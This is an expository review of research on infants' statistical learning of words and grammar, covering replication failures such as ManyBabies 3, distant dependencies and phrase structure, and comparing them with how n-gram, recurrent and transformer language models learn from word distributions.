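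Rabagliati and colleagues also used their meta-analysis to test whether infants rely on a repetition detector. They reasoned that infants who did should learn AAB and ABB more readily than ABA, but the estimated difference was tiny and not significant. This test is weakened by the fact that an infant trained on ABA could also use a repetition detector, by noticing that the ABB test items contain repetitions that the training items lacked.

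The distribution of significant p-values indicated that at least some of the reported learning was real. But when Rabagliati and colleagues analyzed the 28 significant novelty preferences separately from the eight significant familiarity preferences, only the novelty preferences showed evidence of a real effect. The familiarity preferences looked like false positives, so researchers who count a preference in either direction as learning are probably including some false positives, at least on this task.

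That casts doubt on a result that would otherwise fit well with Li and Webb's networks. LouAnn Gerken found in 2006 that nine-month-olds generalized ABA from four sequences with varied syllables, such as *le di le* and *wi je wi*, but not from four that all had *di* in the middle. As with the networks, varied examples seemed to rule out a simpler solution, in this case "*di* comes second." But Gerken's infants showed a familiarity preference. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, also cite a footnote in which Gerken reported failing to reproduce the original AAB and ABB result in pilot work with seven-month-olds. A meta-analysis can easily miss failures that are reported only in footnotes or not reported at all.

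### The original sounds in four Dutch laboratories

Geambașu and colleagues repeated the voicing-controlled experiment as closely as they could. They obtained the original sound files, used the headturn procedure and tested 96 seven-month-olds, six times as many as in 1999. They also registered their plan in advance.

The infants listened for an average of 6.60 seconds to the new pattern and 6.52 seconds to the trained one. The difference in the original study was 1.75 seconds. In the main statistical model, the interval for the difference ran from −0.69 to 0.84 seconds. This excludes an effect of the original size but not the meta-analysis's average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, which would be about 0.6 seconds in these data. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 3.08 in favor of no effect, which the researchers describe as moderate evidence.

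Two laboratories had technical errors. One played the test items in a fixed order to its 17 infants, and the other lost the last three trials for ten infants. Neither error seems likely to have hidden a large effect, and none of the four laboratories found a difference close to the original one. A better objection is that the syllables were English and the infants mostly heard Dutch. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that two minutes may have been too short for infants to get used to the unfamiliar sounds and attend to the pattern.

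### ManyBabies 3

The largest test so far, published in September 2026, was designed for infants from many language backgrounds. Visser and colleagues collected data from 839 infants in 30 laboratories and, after exclusions, analyzed 650 aged 5 to 12 months. Most earlier studies had tested seven-month-olds, so the wide age range let the researchers look for changes with age. In simulations run beforehand, a sample of 400 had a 93 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.1.

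The researchers kept the original two minutes of training and the comparison of ABA with ABB, but changed several other things:

| | 1999, voicing controlled | ManyBabies 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Synthetic | Recorded from a speaker, then edited |
| Sounds | Some specific to English | Common to many languages |
| Length and pitch of syllables | Varied | Nearly equal |
| A and B within a sequence | Sometimes shared a vowel or consonant | Never shared either |
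| Measurement | Headturn | Headturn, central fixation or eye tracking |

The Dutch data showed no sign of learning. The 95 percent confidence interval for infants' attention to the trained pattern ran from about 3 percent shorter to 2 percent longer than their attention to the other pattern. In the original voicing-controlled experiment, infants had listened 31 percent longer to the other pattern. Even an effect equal to the meta-analytic average of 0.25 would have been a difference of roughly 9 percent in the Dutch data, well outside this range.

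Visser and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 29.72 in favor of no effect, which they call strong evidence. But a Bayes factor depends on which effects the alternative hypothesis allows. Theirs allowed effects of any size, including implausibly large ones, and an alternative this broad tends to make the null hypothesis look better. The narrow confidence interval is more persuasive.

Neither age nor exposure to several languages made a detectable difference, and the headturn method did no better than the others. Thirty of the 31 samples (one laboratory contributed two) showed no significant effect. The exception had 15 infants, and one would expect one or two false positives in 31 tests at the 5 percent level. The samples came from laboratories in 16 countries that used the same materials and instructions, and their results varied no more than chance would predict, unlike those of the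 experiments in the meta-analysis.

Two smaller analyses focused on infants who might have been more likely to learn the patterns. One included only the 19 seven-month-olds who were learning English and took the headturn test. The other included 31 infants who accidentally heard four minutes of training instead of two. Neither found an effect, although groups this small could have missed a modest one.

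Visser and colleagues doubt that their new syllables explain the failure. They had expected natural speech to help, and had made A and B easier to tell apart. Later studies that reported learning had also equalized pitch and length. The argument about natural speech is the weakest, since experiments on word segmentation have found clearer novelty preferences with synthetic voices than with human ones. The Dutch replication is stronger evidence against blaming the new syllables, because it used the original sounds and still failed. The researchers can't rule out some unidentified feature of their materials, or changes over 25 years in how infants grow up and in which families volunteer.

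### What a missing preference shows

The 1999 result was remarkable partly because nearly every infant showed it. It now seems very unlikely that hearing two minutes of ABA or ABB reliably makes infants of this age listen longer to the other pattern. The original results may have depended on the particular materials used, been false positives, or overestimated a small effect, as statistically significant results from so few infants tend to do.

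Infants may be able to learn the pattern even if they show little preference on average. An infant may notice a change and not find it interesting. Opposite preferences may also have canceled out, with some infants preferring the familiar pattern and others the new one. Hunter and Ames's account predicts a shift toward novelty with age, but the preference in ManyBabies 3 did not change between 5 and 12 months. Infants of the same age could still have opposite preferences, though these would have to balance closely to produce such a small average difference.

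Defenders of rule learning could also argue that infants can learn rules but do so only with some materials. Visser and colleagues answer that a rule over variables should apply to any A and B that an infant can tell apart. An ability that depends on the exact syllables would fit poorly with the open-ended rules that Marcus and colleagues proposed. This reply is convincing for small changes in sound but less so for larger differences in meaning or interest, because an infant who isn't paying attention can't apply any rule.

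The original argument about neural networks relied on infants succeeding where networks failed. Networks can now learn such patterns, and the failed replications leave only weak evidence that seven-month-olds learn them in two minutes. Children eventually apply grammar to new words, so they must acquire some way of generalizing, but these experiments no longer give good reason to think they have it by seven months.

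Measures that don't depend on preference may help settle the matter. Two offshoots of ManyBabies 3 are using infants' pupil size and blood flow in the brain to test for learning.

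## Distant dependencies, word categories and phrases

A pattern such as ABA spans only three syllables. Grammar arranges whole words, and words and endings that depend on each other are often separated, as *is* and *-ing* are in "she is slowly eating". To find out how much of this structure people can learn from statistics, researchers have built artificial languages that increasingly resemble real ones. Most have tested one-year-olds, toddlers or adults, because infants aged eight months or younger have rarely shown such learning.

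### Word order in a five-word language

*Artificial grammar learning by 1-year-olds leads to specific and abstract knowledge* (Gomez and Gerken, 1999) used a language with five words: *vot*, *pel*, *jic*, *rud* and *tam*. A finite-state grammar generated its sentences. This is a diagram of points joined by arrows, where each arrow is labeled with a word and any path from the start to an exit spells out a sentence. *Vot pel jic* and *pel tam pel pel jic* are sentences in the language, but *vot tam pel rud jic* is not.

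In this study, the same word could appear in several positions with different neighbors, as words do in English, whereas each syllable in the 1996 speech stream had one fixed place in one word. Transitional probabilities in the first two experiments ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. The infants were about a year old and heard ten sentences roughly twice each, in little more than a minute. After a five-minute break, they took a headturn test comparing new grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones.

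| Ungrammatical test sentences | Listening to grammatical sentences | Listening to ungrammatical sentences | Infants who listened longer to grammatical ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last words swapped | 6.71 seconds | 4.61 seconds | 10 of 16 |
| Wrong neighbors inside the sentence | 8.00 seconds | 5.99 seconds | 12 of 16 |
| From a different grammar | 8.82 seconds | 6.45 seconds | 13 of 16 |
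| From a different grammar, with all words new | 6.67 seconds | 5.18 seconds | 12 of 16 |

Gomez and Gerken had predicted that infants would prefer the grammatical sentences, so only a preference in that direction counted as success. But in the first two experiments, every infant was taught the same grammar and might have preferred its sentences even without learning it. The third experiment ruled this out by teaching half of the infants one grammar and half another. The two grammars had no word pairs in common, so infants could have succeeded by noticing pairs they had never heard, without registering how probable the familiar pairs were.

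In the fourth experiment, infants learned a grammar with the words *jed*, *fim*, *tup*, *dak* and *sog*, then heard test sentences made of new words such as *vot* and *pel*. The infants could not rely on remembered word pairs, so Gomez and Gerken concluded that they had abstracted something about the structure. Gomez and Gerken mention two explanations from research on adults. Learners may notice where words repeat, or they may learn the sequence of transitions and then match the new words to the old ones.

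Repetition is the simpler explanation for this result. In 8 of the 20 sentences from one grammar, a word comes twice in a row, as in *vot pel pel jic*, and this never happens in the 20 sentences from the other. An infant could have told the grammars apart by immediate repetition alone, a possibility that also complicates experiments with ABB. The result was only just significant (p = 0.042). There is better evidence that one-year-olds learn which words can follow which than that they learn a grammar independent of its words.

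### Dependencies across a gap

In a nonadjacent dependency, other material comes between two related elements. In *Variability and detection of invariant structure* (2002), Rebecca Gómez tested whether learners can pick one up from exposure. Her sentences had three made-up words, as in *pel kicey jic*, and the first word determined the third regardless of the middle word. One language consisted of sentences of the form *a*X*d* and *b*X*e*, and the other of *a*X*e* and *b*X*d*, where X stands for any middle word. Both languages contained the same pairs of adjacent words, so only the relation between the first and third words could distinguish them.

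*Difficulties in Nonadjacent Dependency Learning in French-Learning Toddlers* (Bodard, Nazzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for 18-month-olds. Each toddler listened for three minutes to one language, whose middle words came from a set of 3, 12 or 24. Only those who heard 24 middle words later listened longer to sentences that broke the dependency. Adults needed the same variety in experiments with three dependencies and sets of 2, 6, 12 or 24 middle words, described in *Impaired statistical learning of non-adjacent dependencies in adolescents with specific language impairment*.

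Gómez's explanation for why more middle words make the language easier to learn is that learners rely on neighboring words as long as these are informative. With three equally common middle words, each follows *a* with a probability of 1/3, and with 24 the probability drops to 1/24. In both cases, *d* always comes two places after *a*. When neighboring words predict each other poorly, this distant relation is the most reliable one. English is similar in that a few function words and endings, such as *is* and *-ing*, surround thousands of different verbs.

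*An attention based associative account of adjacent and nonadjacent dependency learning* offers a rival explanation, in which learners associate whatever they attend to together and need no special search for distant relations. They usually attend to two neighboring words, but when the middle word keeps changing, the unchanging first and last words may stand out and draw their attention instead. Both explanations predict that varying the middle word helps learning. The attention account also fits the importance of pauses, which in Gómez's sentences put the dependent words at the edges, where they are easy to notice. *Prosodic cues enhance infants' sensitivity to nonadjacent regularities* reports that infants learned such dependencies robustly only when statistics and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) worked together.

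In *The Developmental Trajectory of Nonadjacent Dependency Learning*, Gómez and Jessica Maye found no sign that infants learned distant dependencies at 12 months, but saw the first signs at 15 months. The 15-month-olds preferred the familiar pattern, while 17-month-olds preferred the new one. Hunter and Ames's account would predict this shift if learning became more efficient with age.

*Constraints on infants' ability to extract non-adjacent dependencies from vowels and consonants* (Weyers, Männel and Mueller, 2022) cites evidence from brain recordings that infants already detect dependencies between distant syllables at three months, and that this is related to how maturely they process pitch. These results don't contradict the failure at 12 months, because an infant's brain can respond to a violation even if the infant doesn't listen longer to it.

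Toddlers learning Dutch also showed the novelty preference at 18 months. However, when Bodard and colleagues tested 29 French-learning toddlers at 18 months and 31 at 27 months, with 24 middle words, neither age group showed an overall preference. The 27-month-olds looked less during ungrammatical sentences as the test went on, and showed a marginal preference for grammatical ones in the second half of the test.

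Several differences from the 2002 experiment could explain the failure. The toddlers had a little over two minutes of exposure instead of three, and an eye tracker measured how long they looked at a central screen, whereas the earlier experiment measured headturns. They also looked for the maximum of 16 seconds in about a third of the trials at 18 months and 42 percent at 27 months, and looking times at the maximum can't show a preference.

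A dependency helps a child with grammar only if the child can also recognize it with new words. A child who has learned *is ... -ing* from "is kissing" has to recognize it in "is berating". Grama and Wijnen (2018), in *Learning and generalizing non-adjacent dependencies in 18-month-olds*, tested this with elements that, like *is* and *-ing*, were hard to notice. The toddlers learned something abstract about the dependencies, but Grama and Wijnen found no evidence that the toddlers generalized them to new contexts.

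### Categories from shared contexts

Speakers generalize partly by sorting words into categories such as nouns and verbs. Words of the same category tend to occur in the same contexts, so a learner could use those contexts to sort words without knowing what they mean. Toben Mintz examined how well this works in transcripts of speech to children. He collected "frequent frames", pairs of words that often occur with one word between them, such as *you* and *it* in "you want it" and "you see it". The words that filled a given frame mostly belonged to one category. Like Gómez's artificial sentences, a frame has constant outer words and a varying middle word, so a toddler who can track the outer words has a good clue to the middle word's category.

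Mintz's analysis shows what the speech contains, while Gomez and Lakusta (2004) tested what 12-month-olds can use. In their artificial language, one small group of words (*a*) came before two-syllable words and another (*b*) before one-syllable words. The infants distinguished phrases that followed the pattern from phrases that broke it, even though the second word of every test phrase was new. They must therefore have linked the *a* words to a kind of word, not just to particular words. They could do this when 17 percent of the training phrases were exceptions, but not when 33 percent were.

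Toddlers can use such categories to learn what words mean. Jill Lany and Saffran played 22-month-olds an artificial language and then taught them some of its words as names for animals and vehicles. The toddlers learned the names only if context and sound had consistently marked two categories of words beforehand. They also expected new words marked like the animal names to refer to animals.

In both experiments, the categories differed in sound as well as context, whereas English nouns and verbs differ in sound much less reliably. Patricia Reeder, Newport and Aslin removed the sound cue in experiments with adults. Their sentences had the form AXB, like "Bill ate lunch", with several words in each category. The adults accepted new combinations if the X words had occurred with nearly all the same A and B words. If a particular combination was persistently missing, they treated it as an exception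 and did not generalize. Adults can therefore form categories from context alone, which the infants in these experiments did not have to do.

### What signals a phrase

Words also group into phrases, such as "the dog" in "the dog chased a cat". One clue to these groups is that some words require others. *The* requires a noun, but a noun can appear without *the*. In *The Use of Predictive Dependencies in Language Learning*, Saffran taught children and adults an artificial language with one-way dependencies like this. Both groups learned something about its phrases, and Saffran concluded that statistical learning may help people acquire phrase structure.

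Speakers often omit or move a whole phrase but seldom half of one, which gives learners another clue to phrase structure. Suppose a language has six categories of words in the order ABCDEF, with the phrases AB, CD and EF, and that the sentences ABCDEF, CDEF, ABEF and ABCD are equally common. An A word is always followed by a B word, but a B word is followed by a C word in only two of the three sentence types that contain B. The transitional probability is therefore 1 inside a phrase and 2/3 at its edge, the same kind of drop that marks word boundaries in a stream of syllables. Thompson and Newport (2007), in *Statistical Learning of Syntax*, taught adults a miniature language with this property, and the adults learned which categories belonged together.

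The calculation only works for a learner who already has the categories. The probabilities between individual words are much lower and noisier, because any of several B words can follow a given A word.

Saffran et al. (2008) found that twelve-month-old infants learned a language whose phrases contained predictive dependencies, but not a comparable language without them. Cotton-top tamarins used the dependencies only in a simpler language. Saffran et al. suggest that human languages may contain such dependencies because people learn them easily, though they acknowledge that the match between language structure and learning ability could be a coincidence. The result shows that predictive dependencies help infants distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical strings, but it doesn't show whether infants represent phrases as units.

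### Too many statistics

An experimenter who designs an artificial language decides in advance which regularity matters, but an infant at home isn't told which ones do. Even the 1996 stream, with only 12 syllables, allows 144 ordered pairs of neighboring syllables, another 144 pairs with one syllable between them, and 1,728 sequences of three. For a child who knows 1,000 words, there are a million possible pairs of words at each distance, and other regularities can involve pitch, speaker or situation.

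*Statistical Learning Research*, by Frost, Armstrong and Christiansen, examined 118 of the most cited experimental papers from the field's first two decades and found that researchers had mostly studied transitional probabilities, often with small changes to the original task. Such experiments test whether infants can use a statistic that the experimenter has isolated, but not how infants would pick it out from other statistics.

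The biases that Aslin and Saffran rely on to narrow the search come partly from earlier learning, which determines what infants look for next. An infant first hears a sequence of syllables. Once she has found some words, she can hear a sequence of words, which has regularities she couldn't detect before. Infants can take both steps in one session. After hearing made-up words run together in an order set by a finite-state grammar, 12-month-olds distinguished new grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Limited working memory narrows the search further, because a learner who can hold only a few items in mind can't compare elements that are far apart.

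According to Aslin and Saffran, infants generalize broadly when they hear many different examples of a pattern, but stay close to what they heard when they hear only a few. Infants who fail to generalize a difficult pattern may succeed after exposure to a related pattern that is easier to learn.

Biases can even lead learners to change the regularities they hear. Carla Hudson Kam and Newport taught people an artificial language in which nouns were followed by *ka* 67 percent of the time and by *po* otherwise. Adults reproduced roughly these proportions, but young children used *ka* nearly every time, making the language more regular than what they had heard.

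This account explains how each step makes the next one easier. It explains less about the first step, when an infant has learned almost nothing and some bias must already favor syllables over features such as the exact pitch of each sound. It also doesn't explain how Gómez's toddlers discovered that the first word predicts the third. They must have either tracked both the adjacent and the distant relation all along or started tracking the distant one when neighboring words proved unhelpful. The attention account offers one possible explanation, because the constant words could have drawn the toddlers' attention before they had compared any probabilities.

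If earlier learning guides later learning, it should sometimes interfere with it too, and there are hints that it does. Bodard and colleagues review brain recordings indicating that German-learning children learn new distant dependencies from three months until about two years, and then get worse at it. One proposal is that by then their knowledge of German dependencies interferes with learning those of an artificial language.

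### Distant dependencies in toddlers' own language

Toddlers notice some distant dependencies in their own language at about the age when they succeed in Gómez's task. *Recognition of Discontinuous Verbal Dependencies* (2006) describes an experiment by Lynn Santelmann and Peter Jusczyk in which English-learning 18-month-olds listened longer to passages with sentences like "The archeologist is digging for treasures" than to ones with "The archeologist can digging for treasures". They did so only when no more than three syllables separated *is* from *-ing*, the kind of limit a small working memory would produce.

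The French evidence is harder to interpret. Bodard and colleagues describe a study of the agreement between a noun phrase and the pronoun that repeats it, as in *le garçon il arrive* ("the boy he arrives"). Children preferred ungrammatical sentences at 15, 18 and 24 months, grammatical ones at 14 and 21 months, and neither at 20 months. The researchers interpreted these reversals as stages in learning, from surface patterns to grammatical features. But an account that allows so many reversals is difficult to refute, and chance could have produced some of them.

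*Is* and *-ing* are both audible, so a child can link them by noticing that they occur together. Other dependencies involve a position where nothing is pronounced. In "Which dog should the cat bump?", the phrase "which dog" is the object of "bump", although it comes at the start and nothing follows the verb. Perkins and Lidz, in *Eighteen-month-old infants represent nonlocal syntactic dependencies*, tested whether infants know that such a question already has its object. The statement "The cat should bump" needs an object such as "him", but adding "him" to the question gives "Which dog should the cat bump him?", which has one object too many.

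The 18-month-olds listened longer to the grammatical version of both the statements and the questions. Their preference for *him* after a verb reversed between the two types of sentence, so they can't simply have liked hearing it there. Infants aged 14 and 15 months did not distinguish the versions. In earlier studies, some 15-month-olds had seemed to understand questions like these, but Perkins, Feldman and Lidz suggest a simpler explanation in *Mind the Gap*. An infant who knows that *bump* needs an object, and hears that the cat is doing the bumping, may look at the dog that got bumped without connecting it to "which dog".

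Tracking pairs of words would not be enough to learn this dependency. Question phrases take many forms, nothing is pronounced in the object position, and a word at the start of a question may serve a different purpose. In the Mayan language Tz'utujil, for example, *la* only marks a sentence as a question. Perkins and colleagues propose that children first learn which verbs need objects, which English learners begin to do at 15 or 16 months. When an expected object is missing, as after *fix* in "What did David fix?", children would then look for what replaced it.

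A computer model that learned this way from speech to children identified most of the sentences with a moved object. Information about which verbs need objects contributed substantially to its success. The model still learns from distributions, but it collects statistics about violated grammatical expectations as well as words. Its success shows that learning this way is possible, but not whether 18-month-olds do it.

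### Individual differences and later language

If children use statistical learning to acquire language, those who are better at it should, other things being equal, have better language skills. A meta-analysis of 97 studies found a small but significant correlation between statistical learning and language ability. The link tends to be stronger for tasks that use spoken material than for tasks that use pictures. Most of this evidence comes from children and adults tested once, but checking whether statistical learning helps children acquire language requires testing infants and following them for years. One exception is the study mentioned earlier that linked infants' visual learning to their vocabulary 16 months later.

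In *Re‐Evaluating the Role of Statistical Learning*, Lukics, Dobó and colleagues (2026) tested 102 Hungarian-speaking children aged 8 to 15. Thirty-two were developing typically, 26 were autistic, 24 had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and 20 had developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with language that has no evident cause such as hearing loss. The children learned an artificial grammar much like the one Gomez and Gerken used. They also named pictures, repeated sentences of increasing length and complexity, and took tests of memory and reaction time.

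Children who did better on the grammar test after training tended to have larger vocabularies and to repeat sentences more accurately. But the best predictor of both was backward digit span, a measure of verbal working memory based on the longest series of numbers a child could repeat in reverse order. Once a model took memory and speed into account, statistical learning explained comparatively little. The relationships looked similar in all four groups, though the groups may have been too small to detect moderate differences.

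The comparison was uneven because the tests differed in reliability. Lukics and colleagues estimated reliability by splitting each test into random halves and correlating the scores. It was 0.94 for backward digit span, 0.51 for the grammar test after training, and 0.35 for the measure based on reaction times during training. Low reliability weakens correlations. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Sentence repetition has a reliability of 0.97, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.48 with digit span but only 0.35 with the grammar test.

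Scores on the grammar test were also close to chance, which made it hard to tell children apart. The test averaged scores from a two-choice task and a three-choice task, so guessing would yield about 0.42, and the four groups averaged between 0.45 and 0.49. Working memory had a further advantage in predicting sentence repetition, because repeating a long sentence is partly a memory task.

The study therefore gives little support for using these tests to predict a child's language, but it also gives no good reason to dismiss statistical learning. Lukics and colleagues also suggest that older children may rely on working memory and deliberate control when they learn such patterns, which makes it risky to infer how infants learn from how older children do.

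### Phrases inside phrases

In natural languages, phrases contain other phrases. "The cat on the mat by the door" is a noun phrase with two more inside it, and speakers can keep adding more. Because of this property, called recursion, many grammatical rules have to refer to phrases instead of counting words. This is called structure dependence, and English question formation is the standard example.

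Takahashi and Lidz (2009), in *Beyond Statistical Learning in Syntax*, point out that the phrases in Thompson and Newport's language had no internal structure, so an adult could master the language by learning a flat list of pairs (A with B, C with D, E with F). Takahashi and Lidz asked whether learners can also use transitional probabilities to find phrases nested several levels deep.

The infant experiments described here leave that question open too. A finite-state grammar like Gomez and Gerken's represents only the current position in its diagram, so it can't match an unlimited number of nested beginnings with their endings, as speakers must when one "if ... then" contains another. Gómez's toddlers learned relations across a single word, and the infants in the phrase experiment did not have to find one phrase inside another. Perkins and Lidz's 18-month-olds knew a dependency that reaches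 beyond neighboring words to the grammatical role of a phrase. But they had learned it at home over many months, and a listening test can't show how much of it they learned from distributions.

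## How a text-trained model learns from distributions

A text-trained model can learn grammar only from the distribution of tokens in its text, guided by its inductive bias. The simplest such model uses the same statistic that the 1996 experiments tested in infants.

### The syllable stream as a prediction problem

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the *n* − 1 words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) introduce the n-gram model in *Speech and Language Processing* as the simplest kind of language model. When *n* is 2, the model is called a bigram model, and it gives each word its transitional probability from the word before. In a collection of 9,332 questions about restaurants, for example, *I* occurs 2,533 times and *want* follows it 827 times, so the model gives *want* a probability of 0.33 after *I*.

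An infant who tracks transitional probabilities therefore has the same information as a bigram model of syllables. In the 1996 stream, this is enough to predict the second and third syllables of every word with certainty:

| What the learner tracks | Syllable to predict | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitional probabilities | Second or third in a word | 1 | 0 bits |
| Transitional probabilities | First in a word | 1/3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
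| Transitional probabilities | Average over all syllables | | 0.53 bits |
| Syllable frequencies only | Any | 1/12 | log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits |

For a learner who tracks transitions, surprisal rises from 0 to 1.58 bits at the start of each word. The average is 0.53 bits because only one syllable in three begins a word. That is a perplexity of 1.4, meaning the learner is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.4 equally likely syllables each time. A learner who knows only the syllables' frequencies has a perplexity of 12. It finds every syllable equally surprising, so nothing marks the word boundaries. Eight-month-olds distinguished words from part-words in this stream, but their listening times don't show whether they were predicting syllables.

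No model could predict this stream better than a bigram model, however much context it used. The last syllable of a word identifies the word, and the next word is equally likely to be any of the other three. We therefore can't tell from performance on this stream whether a learner is counting pairs or doing something more powerful.

The three-word sentences that Gómez played to toddlers show that predicting a word can require more than the word before it. In *pel kicey jic*, the first word determines the third, but the middle word occurs equally often before each of the two possible endings. After *kicey*, a bigram model therefore gives each ending a probability of 1/2, a surprisal of 1 bit. A model that also uses the first word can reduce the surprisal to 0.

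### Word boundaries as peaks of surprisal

A network can find word boundaries without a table of counts. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a simple recurrent network, the design Marcus later criticized, to predict the next letter in a sequence.

One of Elman's sequences consisted of the chunks *ba*, *dii* and *guuu* in random order. After a *u*, the next letter is another *u* two times out of three, and a bigram model could learn no more than that about what follows a *u*. Elman's network also used its previous internal state, and it learned how many vowels to expect after each consonant and when the next consonant was due. It could not predict which consonant would come, because their order was random.

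For a test closer to language, Elman generated 200 sentences from a vocabulary of 15 words and ran them together into 4,963 letters without spaces. After ten passes through the text, the network's prediction error was high at the start of each word and fell as the network received more of the word. The peaks differed in height, so some boundaries were doubtful, and common word combinations could look like single units. Elman compared this to young children's habit of treating stock phrases as single words. But he warned against taking the simulation as a model of how children acquire words, because prediction is not a child's main goal and children also need the situation and the meaning to establish that a string of sounds is a word.

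Goriely and Buttery (2025), in *BabyLM's First Words*, repeated the idea with modern networks and 31 languages. They converted transcripts of speech around children into phonemes and removed the word boundaries but kept the utterance boundaries. Then they trained small GPT-2-style models to predict the next phoneme, and placed a word boundary wherever prediction became difficult. In every language, the trained models found boundaries better than untrained ones did. About 180,000 words of text were enough, and larger models trained on more text improved little.

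The best cue was usually the probability that the utterance would end at that point, rather than surprisal. It worked best in 12 of the 17 languages for which the researchers had 180,000 words. The end of an utterance is always the end of a word, so sounds that often end utterances are likely to end words elsewhere too. Ordinary speech offers this cue, but the 1996 stream did not because it wasn't divided into utterances. This supports Endress's suspicion that continuous laboratory streams exaggerate how much infants need transitional probabilities at home.

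Scores from different languages are hard to compare because even randomly placed boundaries are often correct when words are short. Untrained models scored 55 out of 100 for Cantonese, whose words average 2.4 phonemes in these transcripts, but 20 for Quechua, whose words average 6.2.

The models also had the problem Charles Yang pointed out in 2004, because a method that looks for peaks can't place two boundaries in a row. In "can I help you", the word *I* is a single phoneme with a boundary on each side, and all four cues Goriely and Buttery tried gave the wrong result for the boundary before *help*. In English, looking for peaks still gave better results overall than using a fixed threshold.

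Goriely and Buttery's result shows that the order of sounds carries information about word boundaries in many languages. It is weaker evidence about how infants learn, which they do not claim to have simulated. Their models learn from phonemes, which leave out accents and background noise, and infants may not yet hear speech in these categories. Models that learn from raw audio do not have to assume that infants do.

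### From counts to vectors and attention

Counting works for 12 syllables but not for the words of a real language. Shakespeare's works, an example used in lecture slides from Vassar College (2025), contain 29,066 different words, which could form about 844 million ordered pairs. He used only 300,000 of these, so a bigram model that relies on plain counts gives the other 99.96 percent a probability of zero. Many of the missing pairs are ungrammatical, but others are good English that he never happened to write, and counts alone don't distinguish the two.

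Longer contexts make the problem worse. The same vocabulary could form about 2 × 10²² sequences of five words. To choose between *bark* and *barks* in "The dogs near the old fence bark", a 5-gram table uses only the four preceding words, "near the old fence", which may never have occurred in the training text. Even if they had, they don't include *dogs*, the word that determines the verb's form. Practical n-gram systems can fall back on shorter sequences that they have counted, but the shortest context here is *fence*, which is misleading because it is singular.

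In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) handled word sequences missing from the training data by having the model apply what it learns about one word to similar words. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also make the model assign a higher probability to a similar sentence about a dog in a kitchen. A table of counts has a separate entry for each sentence, so adding to the count for one doesn't change the count for the other.

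A neural network represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers that starts out random and is adjusted during training. Whenever *sleeps* follows *cat*, training changes the vector for *cat* to make *sleeps* a more probable next word, and it does the same for *dog*. Because the two vectors must produce similar predictions, they become similar. From then on, much of what the network learns from a sentence about cats also changes its predictions about dogs. If each of four words in a sentence has ten close neighbors, one sentence provides some evidence about 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000, others. In this way, the approach Bengio and colleagues proposed overcomes the shortage of examples.

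Elman had already found signs of such classes in 1990. He trained another network on about 27,500 words of two- and three-word sentences such as "woman smash plate". Each of the 29 words had its own input unit, so the input did not indicate which words were alike. The network's internal states nevertheless fell into groups, with nouns apart from verbs, and living things apart from objects. Tony Plate, a colleague, pointed out that such groups could appear even in an untrained network, because Elman had averaged each word's internal states over all its contexts, and words of one class follow similar words. Elman agreed that researchers should check such results with individual occurrences of each word.

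A model needs more than vectors to use the distant *dogs* when predicting the next word. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, use attention. An attention head scores every earlier position in the text by its relevance to the current one. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and passes on a weighted average of the vectors at those positions. If *dogs* receives a weight of 0.8 and the other words share the remaining 0.2, the result mostly carries information about *dogs*, including that it is plural. The calculation doesn't require the relevant word to be close. Training determines which kinds of words receive high weights.

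A transformer can therefore predict *bark* in a sentence it has never encountered, if it has learned that plural nouns go with plural verbs and can pick out the subject. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* reviews experiments that test whether models can do this. In one of the first, a recurrent network made errors in about 7 percent of sentences, but did worse than chance when four nouns that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb. BERT, a transformer, was nearly perfect even with several such nouns. Attention may not be the only reason, since BERT fills in missing words and can also use the text after the verb.

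Kristina Gulordava and colleagues tested whether models rely on which words usually occur together by replacing the content words of sentences with random words of the same grammatical form. The new sentences made as little sense as Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so a table of word sequences would have been almost no help in choosing the verb form. Recurrent networks still chose the right form nearly as often as in ordinary sentences, and BERT later did better.

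Models don't always learn the right rule, though. In "The boy promised the girls to wash himself", the pronoun has to agree with *boy*. GPT-2 performed at chance on sentences like this and tended to favor a pronoun that matched the nearer noun. So attention gives a model access to a distant word, but the model must still learn from its training text to use that word.

### Broad categories before narrow ones

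A model that groups words could start with narrow groups and merge them, or start with broad groups and divide them. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, tested which happens in transformers. They invented a language in which every sentence contains one word from each of four 40-word categories, in the order M, N, P, Q. An extra, uninformative word at the beginning or end of the sentence prevents the model from relying on fixed positions.

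The language has regularities at three levels:

| Level | Example of a regularity | Words that remain possible | Step at which one model had learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Any P word precedes a Q word | 40 | 24,000 |
| Middle | One half of P goes only with one half of Q | 20 | 69,000 |
| Narrow | One quarter of P goes only with one quarter of Q | 10 | 134,000 |

The researchers saw these stages in a single model, whose word vectors they inspected every 1,000 training steps. They then trained 100 more models and measured how much probability each gave to the correct category in new sentences. On average, these models also learned the broad categories first and the narrow ones last. So did models trained on versions of the language in which M, N and P came in a different order.

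Early in training, the models overgeneralized. After 15,000 steps, one model's 40 most probable continuations of a certain type of sentence were exactly the 40 Q words. But within Q, it ranked some words that never occurred in that context above others that did.

Some accounts of child language, such as Michael Tomasello's, propose the opposite path, in which children begin with patterns tied to particular words. A child might first learn that the one who kicks comes before *kick* and the thing kicked comes after it. The child forms a general pattern for actions only after learning similar patterns for other verbs. On this account, children's early grammar is too narrow, rather than too broad as the transformers' was. But children also overgeneralize, as when they say "he goed", so neither path describes everything they do.

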